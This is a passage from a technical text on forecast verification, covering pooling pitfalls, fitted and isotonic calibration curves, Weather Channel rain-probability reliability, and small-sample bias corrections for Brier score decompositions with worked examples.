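The 4,794 pairs in the sample of shortest-lead seasonal outlooks amount to about 48 independent cases, from three independent regions and 16 separate seasons. If the true frequency of warm seasons were one third, the observed 49% would be 23 standard errors too high with 4,794 independent cases, but only a little over two with 48. With 48 cases, the excess of wet seasons is slightly less than two standard errors. Wilks's sample alone therefore gives moderate evidence of warming, which the later record makes convincing.

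The problem gets worse when an evaluator splits the sample. For wet summers at leads of 7.5 to 12.5 months, Wilks reports a slope of 7.56, which would mean that wet summers became almost eight points more frequent for each one-point increase in the forecast. He reads the summer results as strong resolution that would justify bolder forecasts. Treating the roughly 5,500 pairs as independent gives the slope a standard error of about 0.9, but the pairs come from only three summers, and the forecasts hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.007. With nine independent cases, the standard error would be over 20. Wilks doubted that the data could support splitting by lead time, season and Pacific temperature at once.

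The same caution applies to Wilks's finding that most of the skill for precipitation came from periods when the tropical Pacific was warm. The four years contained one strong El Niño, in 1997–98, which Barnston, Leetmaa and colleagues (1999) describe as a unique opportunity for the forecasters to apply what they knew with more confidence than before. Wilks also sorted the outlooks by the Pacific temperature during the season being forecast, which forecasters did not yet know when they issued the outlooks. In notes to a chart of its own scores, the Climate Prediction Center attributed the peaks of the late 1990s partly to chance, because the forecasters had favored a category over only a small area and had some good hits there.

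Pooling over places cannot replace pooling over time. Mason imagines ten stations that all receive an 80% forecast of above-median rain for the same season, and six of them then have above-median rain. This does not show overconfidence, because the stations share the same weather and the season counts as little more than one case. To get realistic error bars, an evaluator can use a block bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times from randomly drawn blocks of consecutive months and keeps all the areas in each block together. Mason recommends it when the pooled seasons overlap or adjoin.

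### False skill from mixed base rates

Pooling can also make forecasts appear skillful when they are not. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where the best possible forecast is the island's own climate. Suppose that an event happens on 10% of days on one island and on 90% of days on the other, and a forecaster always states the local figure. The Brier score on each island is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An evaluator who pools the islands finds that the event happened on half of all days, so the reference forecast is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.25. The skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, although the forecaster knows nothing about any particular day. In Murphy's decomposition, the variation between the islands appears as resolution.

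The false skill also makes real differences between forecasts harder to see. When the islands differ greatly, good and mediocre forecasts both get a pooled score close to perfect.

Pooling also gives places unequal weight. In a second simulation, the forecasts were worthless on one island and good on the other, and the event was a temperature above a fixed threshold. Hamill and Juras used the equitable threat score, the modern name for Gilbert's chance-corrected score from the Finley debate. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the scores were roughly 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19. They then made temperatures more variable on the second island, so that the event occurred there on 26% of days. That island's score rose to 0.53. The pooled score rose to 0.50, because more than 98% of the hits now came from the second island.

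Real forecasts show the effect too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States. The score was 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain falls and averaged the groups' scores.

They suggest computing the reference forecast, or the whole skill score, separately for each group of places with similar climates and then averaging. An evaluator can also define the event relative to the local climate, for example as a temperature in the top third for that place, so that the base rate is the same everywhere. With any method, they advise first checking that a forecast of the local climate scores zero.

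The Center's outlooks define their categories by local thirds, which removes most of the pooling problem, but part of it returned in 1995–98 because the climate had shifted by different amounts in different regions. At the shortest seasonal lead, warm seasons occurred about 60% of the time in the northwest and 31% in the north-central states. A forecaster who always gave the northwest a higher chance of warmth would show resolution in the pooled sample without distinguishing one year from another. Some users would value that information, but it would not tell them which winters will be mild. Mason suggests reporting the skill due to trends separately from the skill at predicting year-to-year changes.

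Wilks's results varied widely by region, which the pooled diagrams do not show. At leads of 4.5 to 12.5 months, the pooled slope for warm seasons was 1.68, but it was −0.21 in the northwest, 0.67 in the north-central states and 0.74 in the northeast. Most of the resolution at those leads came from the south. The regional differences were larger for precipitation. The precipitation outlooks had good resolution in the south and northwest up to 6.5 months ahead. In the north-central and northeastern states, however, most of the slopes were negative, and Wilks thought the outlooks were probably useless for any purpose.

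## Rain probabilities: fitted models and monotone curves

The straight lines that Wilks fitted to the seasonal outlooks are half of a model that he and Murphy had published two years earlier for rain probability forecasts. If forecasters state the probability in tenths, there are eleven possible forecasts and two outcomes, so the joint distribution has 11 × 2 − 1 = 21 free quantities. Ten describe how often the forecasters use each value, and eleven describe how often rain follows each one.

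Murphy and Wilks (1998), in *A case study of the use of statistical models in forecast verification*, replaced the 21 quantities with four parameters. Two define a beta distribution for p(f), and two define a straight line for the calibration function. They fitted this model to selected samples of rain forecasts and used the parameters, and simple functions of them, to compare types of forecast, locations and lead times. They meant it as a middle course between computing one score and examining dozens of frequencies. The fitted curves also smooth out some of the chance variation in a small sample.

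### Skill from four constants

The beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, and its density at f is proportional to

f^(α − 1) × (1 − f)^(β − 1)

If α and β are both above 1, the density has a single hump, which suits a cautious forecaster who stays near the average. If both are below 1, the density is highest near 0 and 1, which suits a forecaster who is usually sure. Rain forecasts in a fairly dry climate tend to have α below 1 and β above 1, with most forecasts close to zero and a long tail of higher ones. The frequency of a rounded forecast such as 0.1 is the area under the curve between 0.05 and 0.15.

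The mean m and variance s² of the forecasts follow from the two constants:

m = α/(α + β) and s² = m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1)

For the calibration function, write c(f) = a + b f. Averaging over all the forecasts gives the base rate, q = a + b m. Resolution is the variance of c(f). Adding the constant a to every value does not change the variance, and multiplying by b multiplies it by b², so

resolution = b² s²

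Reliability is the average of [f − c(f)]². If d is the departure of a forecast from the mean, then f − c(f) = (m − q) + (1 − b) d. When one squares this and averages, the cross term disappears because d averages to zero, which leaves

reliability = (m − q)² + (1 − b)² s²

The first part comes from overall bias and the second from a wrong slope. The Brier score is still reliability minus resolution plus q(1 − q).

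Suppose that α = 0.6, β = 1.4 and rain follows a forecast f with frequency 0.02 + 0.85 f. The mean forecast is 0.6/2 = 0.3 and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7/3 = 0.07. Then

- base rate = 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.275
- resolution = 0.85² × 0.07 = 0.0506
- reliability = (0.3 − 0.275)² + 0.15² × 0.07 = 0.0022
- Brier score = 0.0022 − 0.0506 + 0.275 × 0.725 = 0.151
- skill score = 1 − 0.151/0.1994 = 0.243

This forecaster's rain probabilities are too high on average and slightly overconfident, since rain follows only 87% of forecasts of 1.0. But correcting both faults would raise the skill score only to 0.0506/0.1994 = 0.254. The forecaster would need to know more about the weather to do much better.

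The same constants describe the likelihood-base rate factorization. The mean forecast is m + b s²/q (0.52 here) before rain and m − b s²/(1 − q) (0.22 here) before dry weather.

These results use only the beta distribution's mean and variance, not its shape. The shape matters for questions about particular users. For example, someone who can protect against a loss for 30% of its size would do so on 42% of days with these forecasts, at an average total cost of 0.19 of the loss per day. Without forecasts, the best policy is never to protect, which costs an average of 0.275 of the loss per day.

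### The Weather Channel's forecasts

With enough forecasts, counting how often it rained at each stated probability can reveal what a fitted line misses. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, copied rain probabilities from the broadcaster's website every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They chose one city in each US state, then dropped eight where the nearest weather station was more than 20 km away. The remaining 42 cities gave 169,163 forecasts, for the same day and up to nine days ahead. They checked each forecast against hourly rainfall records for the 12 daytime hours it covered.

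The published means, variances and correlations are enough to calculate the model's constants. The mean and standard deviation of the forecasts determine α and β.

| Lead time | Mean forecast | Standard deviation of forecasts | a | b | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.06 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 1 day | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 3 days | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.09 | 1.23 | 0.16 |
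| 5 days | 0.23 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 7 days | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 9 days | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

The four constants show a real problem at long lead times. Skill must fall as the lead time grows, but reliability need not, because a forecaster who knows less can stay closer to the base rate. Up to five days ahead, the slope was 1 or more. At seven days it was about half that, and by nine days the forecasts were becoming bolder again. Reliable nine-day forecasts with the same correlation would have had a standard deviation of 0.06, a third of the actual figure. A meteorologist at the company told Bickel and Kim that its staff rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, so those were essentially raw computer output.

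The line also describes these nine-day forecasts well. It gives a rain frequency of 13% after a forecast of 0 and 33% after a forecast of 0.6, the highest forecast used. The frequencies Bickel and Kim counted ranged from 12% to 32%.

### What the line hides

The fitted line is misleading for same-day forecasts. It is about 5 points below the diagonal everywhere, so a user would conclude that the Weather Channel slightly exaggerated every probability. Bickel and Kim's counts show that forecasts from 0.4 to 0.9 were well calibrated and that nearly all the exaggeration was in the low ones. The company forecast a 0.2 chance of rain 4,930 times, and rain followed 5.5% of the time, but the line gives 14.7%. For a forecast of 0, the line gives an impossible frequency of −6%.

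These misses are far too large to be chance. Bickel and Kim called a forecast value miscalibrated if the observed frequency fell outside a 99% interval around it, which for 0.2 runs from 18.5% to 21.5%. The interval assumes independent cases, but rain in neighboring states is correlated. Even if the 4,930 cases were equivalent to only 493 independent ones, the observed 5.5% would be eight standard errors below 20%.

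Forecasts of 0.2 were still informative, since it rained less than a third as often as usual after them, but forecasting the base rate of 18% on those days would have given a better Brier score.

Bickel and Kim traced the fault to the company's software. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than setting the probabilities themselves. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The cutoff for a dry forecast was 29%, so the program seems to have treated all lower probabilities as nearly equivalent.

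The beta distribution does not capture the effect of this software on p(f). With the same mean and variance as the same-day forecasts, it puts 21% of them at 0.1 and 14% at 0.2, whereas the company forecast those values on 14% and 28% of occasions. At eight days, the beta distribution gives about 8% to 0.5 and 6% to 0.6, but the computer forecast 0.5 less than 1% of the time and 0.6 24% of the time. Bickel and Kim concluded that the guidance artificially avoided 0.5, and a smooth curve with two constants cannot have such a gap.

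The Brier score cannot reveal any of these errors, because a least-squares line gives exactly the right score even when it fits badly. The gaps between c(f) and the line average to zero and are uncorrelated with f. If D is the average squared gap, the true reliability and resolution terms are therefore both D higher than the line's, and these increases cancel in the score. Among the same-day forecasts, those of 0.2 alone contribute 0.284 × 0.092² = 0.0024 to D, which nearly doubles the reliability term, from 0.0027 to at least 0.0051.

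The fitted line does capture a difference between seasons. The same-day forecasts were too high by 0.09 on average from April to September, with a skill score of 0.22, and by 0.03 in the other months, with a skill score of 0.44. Lines fitted separately to the two seasons have similar slopes, but at f = 0 the warm-season line is at −0.11 and the cool-season line is at −0.03.

A straight line better describes forecasts without such a quirk. Murphy and Winkler found in 1992 that their samples of National Weather Service rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated and unbiased, and the true calibration function for such forecasts is close to the diagonal.

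### Pooling adjacent violators

In 2021, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed a method that assumes only that the frequency of rain does not fall as the forecast rises. Statisticians call the best-fitting curve that never falls an isotonic regression, and an algorithm from 1955 called pooling adjacent violators finds it. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the algorithm was already well known for recalibration, but its use for reliability diagrams is recent.

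Take eight days with eight different forecasts, sorted from lowest to highest, and write 1 for rain:

| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted frequency | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The algorithm starts with each outcome as its own frequency and works upward. The outcomes at 0.1 and 0.2 are in order. At 0.3 the frequency falls from 1 to 0, which violates the assumption, so the algorithm pools the two days and gives both their average, 1/2. The 0 at 0.4 is below 1/2, so that day joins the pool and the average becomes 1/3. The days at 0.6 and 0.7 both have rain and cause no violation. The dry day at 0.8 causes one, and pooling it with 0.7 gives 1/2. This is below the 1 at 0.6, so the algorithm adds that day too, and the average becomes 2/3. The last day causes no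 violation, and the frequencies are now in order.

Averaging is the right correction. If the best unrestricted values for two neighboring groups are in the wrong order, the best permitted values are equal, and the single value that minimizes a group's squared error is its mean. The pools act as bins, but the data determine their number and edges.

The same curve is also best for every user who trusts the order of the forecasts but not their values. Such a user picks a cutoff and protects on all the days above it. The net saving is the number of rainy days among them minus the cost-loss ratio r times the number of days protected. With r = 0.5, the best cutoff in the example is between 0.4 and 0.6. Three of the four days above it have rain, for a saving of 3 − 2 = 1, and no other cutoff does as well. The fitted frequency passes 0.5 at this cutoff, and for any other r the best cutoff is likewise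 where the fitted frequency passes r. Since every proper score is a weighted average over such users, no other nondecreasing curve does better on any proper score.

Dimitriadis and colleagues then split the score as Siegert did, with the pooled frequencies as the recalibrated forecasts:

miscalibration = score of the issued forecasts − score of the pooled frequencies

discrimination = score of the base rate − score of the pooled frequencies

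In the example, the Brier scores are 0.225 for the issued forecasts, 0.167 for the pooled frequencies and 0.25 for the base rate. Miscalibration is 0.058 and discrimination is 0.083, so the decomposition of the issued forecasts' score is 0.058 − 0.083 + 0.25 = 0.225. Murphy's original formula, applied to eight forecasts that each occur once, would give a reliability term of 0.225 and the maximum resolution, 0.25. The discrimination term here replaces Murphy's resolution, whereas Brown uses "discrimination" for the gap between mean forecasts.

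Neither term can be negative, for any proper score, and the parts always add up exactly. When the forecasts take a few fixed values and the event frequency already rises with each value, the algorithm pools nothing and the terms equal Murphy's reliability and resolution. Forecasters A and B at the start meet these conditions, so their values stay the same.

### Nine, ten or eleven bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the method on day-ahead forecasts of the probability of rain at Niamey, Niger, for 86 days from July to September 2016. One set of forecasts came from ECMWF's 52-member ensemble after a statistical correction. Its reliability diagram, drawn in the usual way with equally wide bins, changed drastically depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 bins. With 10 bins, it had a sharp upward spike near 0.25.

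With ten bins, 86 forecasts average fewer than nine per bin. The standard error of a frequency near one half is then about 17 percentage points, and moving one forecast across a bin edge can change the frequency by 10. Using fewer bins would reduce the noise but would group forecasts for which the true chance of rain differs. With m bins and N forecasts, the variance of each frequency is proportional to m/N and the squared error from grouping is proportional to 1/m². The two shrink at the same rate if m grows like the cube root of N, which is only 4.4 for 86 forecasts. The total squared error then falls like N^(−2/3), and the pooling algorithm achieves the same rate without requiring a choice of m.

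The decomposition for the four sets of forecasts at Niamey is as follows. Uncertainty is 0.244 for all of them.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Reference based on climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Logistic model based on data alone | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

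The raw ensemble scored worse than always forecasting the base rate, though it was second best at separating wet days from dry ones. Its fitted curve has two long flat steps. Rain followed 12.5% of the time when between 9 and 20 of the 52 members predicted it, and 48% of the time when between 21 and 42 did, so a user could have treated a 40% forecast and an 80% forecast as the same. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination. A correction that preserved the order of the forecasts could not have reduced discrimination, so this one must have reordered some days. The loss is only 0.014, however, and 86 days from a single rainy season are too few to rule out chance.

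Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a consistency band around the diagonal to show how much a curve might vary by chance. Assuming the forecasts are reliable, they generate many sets of artificial outcomes from them and fit a curve to each set. If the curve fitted to the actual outcomes leaves the 90% band, that is evidence of miscalibration. In simulations, the bands were accurate or slightly too wide. The method assumes that cases are exchangeable, which may not hold for rain on consecutive days.

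The miscalibration term has a related weakness. The fitted curve follows chance variations in the sample, which makes the recalibrated forecasts score too well, so a reliable forecaster will usually appear somewhat miscalibrated. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) avoids this by fitting the curve to one part of the sample and scoring it on another.

### When the order is wrong

A monotone curve cannot show event frequencies that fall as the forecast rises. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains that the curve has a horizontal segment where they fall, which also signals a lack of reliability. The segment does not show whether the frequencies were level or falling.

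In the reversed forecasts from Stanski and colleagues, rain follows 30% forecasts 70% of the time and 90% forecasts 20% of the time. If the two forecasts are equally common, Murphy's resolution is 0.0625. The algorithm that fits a monotone curve pools both forecasts at 45%, so discrimination is zero. A fitted line would have a negative slope and give the same resolution as Murphy's formula. For the precipitation forecasts where Wilks found negative slopes, a monotone curve would have shown that the forecasts were useless but not that they were backward.

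Dimitriadis and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that practitioners routinely dismiss decreasing estimates as artifacts. That is usually reasonable, because it would be odd for a forecaster to raise the probability of rain when rain becomes less likely. With a small sample, a dip in the curve is much more likely to be noise than a mistake of this kind.

Even when the assumption is false, the pooled frequencies become reliable with enough data. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) proved this in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* by counting the steps. Each step's value is a fraction, the average of zeros and ones. The values 0 and 1 need one day each, 1/2 needs two, and 1/3 and 2/3 need three each, so adding steps requires more data. Eight days can produce at most four steps, as in the example above, and 86 days at most 18. For a large number of days N, the maximum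 is about 0.88 N^(2/3), less than a third of an earlier bound by Dimitriadis and colleagues.

With so few steps, most of the data must fall in steps that contain many cases, where the average outcome is close to the true event frequency. Rossellini and colleagues could therefore bound the average gap between a fitted value and the event frequency among new cases that receive that value. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound shrinks like N^(−1/6) for any relationship between forecasts and outcomes, provided that the cases are independent. Halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data, but it covers the worst case, and most real samples should do better. Platt scaling, which recalibrates with an S-shaped logistic curve, can have no such guarantee. The curve gives each different forecast its own corrected value, and if no two cases share a value, no sample can show how often the event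 follows it.

The guarantee covers only reliability. A forecaster who always states the base rate also satisfies it, and the algorithm produces this constant forecast in the example of the reversed forecasts.

### Fitted curves against steps

If the true calibration function is a line, a fitted line has a smaller error than a monotone curve, because its error falls like 1/N instead of N^(−2/3). *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) makes the same point about Platt scaling, which may need less data than isotonic regression if the logistic shape is right but can be biased if it is wrong. Isotonic regression tends to overfit small samples. Bradley, Hashino and Schwartz (2003), in *Distributions-oriented verification of probability forecasts for small data samples*, found statistical models most useful with a few hundred forecast-observation pairs or fewer.

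In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the pooled curve had a smaller error than every binning rule at every sample size. This does not settle which method to use. The researchers generated all the outcomes from reliable forecasts, so the monotone assumption was always true. A straight line would also have had the right shape, but they did not include one in the comparison.

A small sample often cannot show that the fitted line is wrong, either. Among 86 of the Weather Channel's same-day forecasts, about 24 would be forecasts of 0.2, and in most such samples rain would follow at most one of them. Even if the fitted line were right, a count that low would occur about 11% of the time, so an ordinary test at the 5% level would not reject the line. Someone with only those 86 forecasts would have no good reason to suspect the fault that Bickel and Kim found.

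The steps are least reliable at the two ends. In the eight-day example, the fitted frequency is 0 for a forecast of 0.1 and 1 for a forecast of 0.9, each based on a single day. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) describes the same problem in insurance pricing. If the policy with the lowest predicted cost also has the smallest claim, its fitted value is that claim, with no averaging. The guide recommends isotonic regression for inspecting calibration but finds the recalibrated values often too crude for setting prices.

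One way to make the curve less crude is to smooth the steps. *Calibration in Context* (2026) places a point at the median forecast of each pool and joins the points with straight lines. In the example, the points are at forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.4, which shared a frequency of 0.33, now get 0.17 and 0.42. Because each forecast has its own value again, the proof by Rossellini and colleagues does not apply to the smoothed curve.

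The largest recent comparison concerns machine-learning classifiers, which also give probabilities for yes-or-no events. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, recalibrated 21 of them on real data sets, fitting each method to cases they had held back from training and scoring it on others. These are the average changes for four of the methods, with negative numbers for improvements:

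| Method | Change in logarithmic score | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | slightly worse | −3.7% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | improved |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | −3.9% |
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | −4.1% |

Isotonic regression was nearly as good as the best methods on one score but harmful on the logarithmic score, probably because the fitted curve had values of 0 and 1 at its ends, which the logarithmic score penalizes much more heavily. Venn–Abers prediction corrects this fault. It fits the monotone curve twice for each new case, once as if the event had happened and once as if it had not. For a new forecast of 0.05 in the eight-day example, the two fits give 0.4 and 0, and the method combines them into a probability between the two.

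Beta calibration is a smooth curve with three constants, and it follows from the likelihood-base rate factorization. Suppose that the forecasts before rain follow one beta distribution and those before dry weather another. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds of rain after a forecast f as

c(f)/[1 − c(f)] = K f^A / (1 − f)^B

where A and B are differences between the constants of the two distributions and K also depends on the base rate. With A, B and K all equal to 1, the curve is the diagonal, so beta calibration can leave reliable forecasts alone. A logistic curve fitted directly to the probabilities cannot, because no choice of its constants gives the diagonal. Unlike Murphy and Wilks's line, the beta curve always stays between 0 and 1. It improved the logarithmic score in 67% of the trials, more often than any other method, while Platt scaling did so in half of them.

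No method was best everywhere. The classifiers that were strongest before recalibration seldom improved, and some got worse. Part of that loss may come from the experiment's design, since holding back cases for recalibration left fewer for training. A weather service that recalibrates with its archive of past forecasts would not lose training cases this way. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) also found that isotonic regression worsened the Brier score under some conditions, but it gives no confidence intervals for those differences.

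## Seasonal flow forecasts for the Des Moines River and small-sample error

Daily rain forecasts give a weather service hundreds of forecast-observation pairs a year for each city, but a forecast of a river's September flow gives only one, so several decades of records yield just 40 or 50. Hashino, Bradley and Schwartz (2007) faced this problem in *Evaluation of bias-correction methods for ensemble streamflow volume forecasts*, a study of monthly flow in the Des Moines River at Stratford, Iowa, just upstream of a reservoir. They had 48 pairs for each calendar month, one for every year from 1949 to 1996. Because there was no long archive of real forecasts, they used hindcasts, which are made long after the event from information available before it.

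Droughts and floods matter most on a river, and a small sample contains few of them. A flow so low that it occurs in only 5% of years turns up two or three times in 48 years on average, and there is a 9% chance that it never does. Pooling forecasts from other places and times helps less than it did for rain forecasts. Bradley, in *Ensemble Streamflow Forecast Verification*, lists the difficulty of doing so among the particular challenges of hydrology.

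### Measures that need no bins

The evaluator turns the flow forecast into a probability f of some yes-or-no event, such as a flow in the lowest third of the record. The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In 2003 Bradley and colleagues showed that most measures of forecast quality can then be calculated from simple averages over the pairs of f and o. This method works whether the forecasts take a few fixed values or any value between 0 and 1.

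Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts, q the frequency of the event, m1 the mean forecast before events and m0 the mean forecast before non-events. Squaring f − o gives f² − 2fo + o². The product fo equals f when the event happens and 0 otherwise, and o² equals o, so the average is

Brier score = s² + m² − 2 q m1 + q

Writing u for the uncertainty q(1 − q), the other measures are

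- skill score = 1 − (Brier score)/u
- discrimination = m1 − m0
- correlation r = (m1 − m0) √u / s

Suppose an event happens in a third of seasons, the mean forecast is 0.6 before events and 0.2 before non-events, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3. The overall mean forecast is then 1/3, and the Brier score is 0.09 + 0.111 − 0.4 + 0.333 = 0.134. The uncertainty is 0.222, so the skill score is 0.40, and the correlation is 0.63.

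Reliability and resolution are harder, because both depend on the calibration function c(f), the frequency of the event after each forecast. Among seasons with the same forecast, the average of o is c(f), so the average of f c(f) equals the average of fo, which is q m1. Expanding the squares therefore gives

reliability = s² + m² − 2 q m1 + average of c(f)²

resolution = average of c(f)² − q²

Every term here is a simple average except the last term of the first line, which appears again in the second. The outcome divides the 48 seasons into two groups, both usually large enough to average. The forecasts divide the seasons into one group for each distinct forecast. In Bradley's sample of September forecasts, the probability differs from season to season (0.805 for 1949, 0.952 for 1950 and 0.128 for 1951), so each group contains a single season.

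Murphy and Winkler published a split of the skill score in 1992 that avoids c(f):

skill score = r² − (r − s/√u)² − (m − q)²/u

The first term, called potential skill, is the skill that would remain if a straight-line correction removed every bias. The second is the loss from forecasts that are too extreme or not extreme enough, and the third is the loss from forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Hydrologists call these two losses conditional and unconditional bias. Their sum equals the reliability term of Murphy and Wilks's fitted line divided by u, so it does not reflect any curvature in the true calibration function.

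### Why bins exaggerate unreliability

The traditional way to estimate c(f) is to sort the forecasts into K bins and count. Suppose that bin k contains n seasons, all with the forecast f, and that the true frequency of the event after that forecast is c. The frequency that the evaluator observes differs from c by chance, with variance c(1 − c)/n. Write v for c(1 − c). The squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is then, on average,

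(f − c)² + v/n

The reliability term weights each bin by its share of the seasons, n/N. The n cancels, so every bin adds v/N to the total, however many seasons it contains. Over K bins,

average estimate of reliability = true reliability + K v/N

where v is now the average over the bins. With 10 bins, v = 0.15 and 50 pairs, the excess is 10 × 0.15/50 = 0.03. Forecaster B at the start, who said 0.9 when rain followed 75% of the time, had a reliability term of 0.0225. A perfectly reliable forecaster with 50 seasons in 10 bins would therefore appear worse calibrated than B.

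The resolution term contains the same chance variation, so it is too large by about Kv/N − u/N. The uncertainty term is too small by u/N, because the evaluator measures the spread of the outcomes around the sample's own average. These errors cancel in the Brier score, which is an unbiased estimate.

Ferro and Fricker (2012) point out in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that estimated resolution can also be too low. If two forecasts are equally common, and the event follows one 5% of the time and the other 95% of the time, Kv is 0.095 and u is 0.25, so the estimate is slightly low.

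As with the monotone curves for rain, recalibrated forecasts score too well on the seasons used to recalibrate them. When the recalibration uses bins, their Brier score is too low by Kv/N on average. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, an assessment based only on the two estimated terms will therefore mislead.

Using three bins instead of ten would reduce the excess to 0.009, but it would group forecasts that differ. The decomposition is then exact only for the binned forecasts, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) stresses, though the sum of its terms can be close to the Brier score of the original forecasts. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert (2013) sorted ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden into 10 bins. The three terms added up to 0.0875, and the Brier score of the original forecasts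 was 0.0868.

### Subtracting the excess

Since the formula for the excess is known, an evaluator can estimate it and subtract it. Write y for the observed frequency in a bin of n seasons, and Y for the observed frequency in the whole sample. Ferro and Fricker's estimates are

- excess = (1/N) Σ y(1 − y) n/(n − 1), summing over the bins with at least two seasons
- corrected reliability = reliability − excess
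- corrected resolution = resolution − excess + Y(1 − Y)/(N − 1)
- corrected uncertainty = Y(1 − Y) N/(N − 1)

The factor n/(n − 1) is the usual adjustment for a variance computed from a sample. The corrected terms still add up to the same Brier score. Ferro and Fricker proved that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. One obstacle is that a bin with a single season gives no estimate of its own variance.

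Here is an invented example with 48 seasons:

| Forecast | Seasons | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 12 | 4 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 0.667 |

The estimated excess is (0.080 + 0.242 + 0.242)/48 = 0.012, and the two sets of estimates are:

| Term | Usual estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.002 | −0.009 |
| Resolution | 0.057 | 0.050 |
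| Uncertainty | 0.207 | 0.211 |
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.152 |

True reliability cannot be negative, but the estimate is negative because the observed frequencies happen to be closer to the forecasts than they usually would be even for a perfectly reliable forecaster. An evaluator can interpret the negative estimate as no evidence of unreliability.

Siegert's modification applies as much of the correction as it can while keeping every term within its possible range. In the example, it applies a fifth of the correction. Reliability becomes zero, but resolution falls only to 0.056, so most of the excess in resolution remains.

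Siegert tested the correction on artificial forecasts whose true reliability and resolution he knew. The forecasts took six values, and each sample had 250 pairs of forecasts and observations. Over 100 samples, the usual estimates of reliability and resolution were both too high by 0.003 on average, about a tenth of the true values of 0.034 and 0.029. The corrected estimates were too low by 0.001 for reliability and by 0.0003 for resolution. The correction hardly changed the spread of the estimates, and it reduced the average squared error by 5% for reliability and 11% for resolution.

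With 250 pairs, the bias in the reliability estimate was only a quarter of the estimate's standard deviation across samples, so correcting it helped only modestly. The bias shrinks like 1/N and the standard deviation roughly like 1/√N, so with 50 pairs the bias would be about half the standard deviation or more, and correcting it would be more worthwhile.

The correction can also matter in large samples when the forecasts are nearly reliable. For Siegert's Dresden forecasts, which cover more than 3,000 days, it reduced the reliability term from 0.0009 to 0.0004, within one standard error of zero. His standard errors assume that the days are independent, which is doubtful for daily temperatures. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for September flows a year apart.

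Machine learning researchers later met the same problem. They often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency over a set of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues criticize this measure as unstable and biased. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) analyses the squared version and compares the usual estimate with a corrected one from meteorology. For a given accuracy, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of bins with the usual estimate, and in proportion to the square root of the number of bins with the corrected one. Roughly speaking, the excess Kv/N grows with the number of bins K, but subtracting it leaves only chance errors, which partly cancel across bins. With the corrected estimate, four times as many bins therefore need about twice as many cases instead of four times as many.

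### Modelling the calibration function

In 2003, Bradley and colleagues proposed instead using a statistical model to estimate the measures that depend on c(f). In simulations of two forecasting examples, the model often gave much better estimates, mostly by reducing bias. For very small samples, it also slightly reduced the variation from one sample to another. The model helped most with small samples and with rare events, whose quality measures vary a lot by chance.

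The size of the bias explains much of this. Fitting a curve with P adjustable constants by least squares adds about Pv/N to the estimated reliability, just as using K bins adds Kv/N. With v = 0.15 and N = 50 pairs, the bias is 0.006 for a straight line, which has two constants, and 0.03 for ten bins.

A straight line may get the shape of the curve wrong, and that error does not shrink as the sample grows. For the Weather Channel's same-day rain forecasts, the line missed at least 0.0024 of the reliability term. If the average variance were again 0.15, ten bins would have a larger bias than the line in any sample of up to several hundred pairs, and a smaller one beyond about 750.

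Ferro and Fricker's correction, published nine years later, removes much of the same bias without assuming a shape. It still needs several forecasts in each bin, which is awkward with 48 different probabilities.

Neither method can do much about the error that comes from which seasons happen to be in the sample. If an unusual number of wet years follow forecasts of dry conditions, both the smooth curve and the bins will reflect it. Only more years of data reduce that error.

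### How uncertain a skill score is

Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, derived error bars for the Brier score and the skill score. The Brier score is the average of N squared errors, so its sampling variance is the variance of one squared error divided by N:

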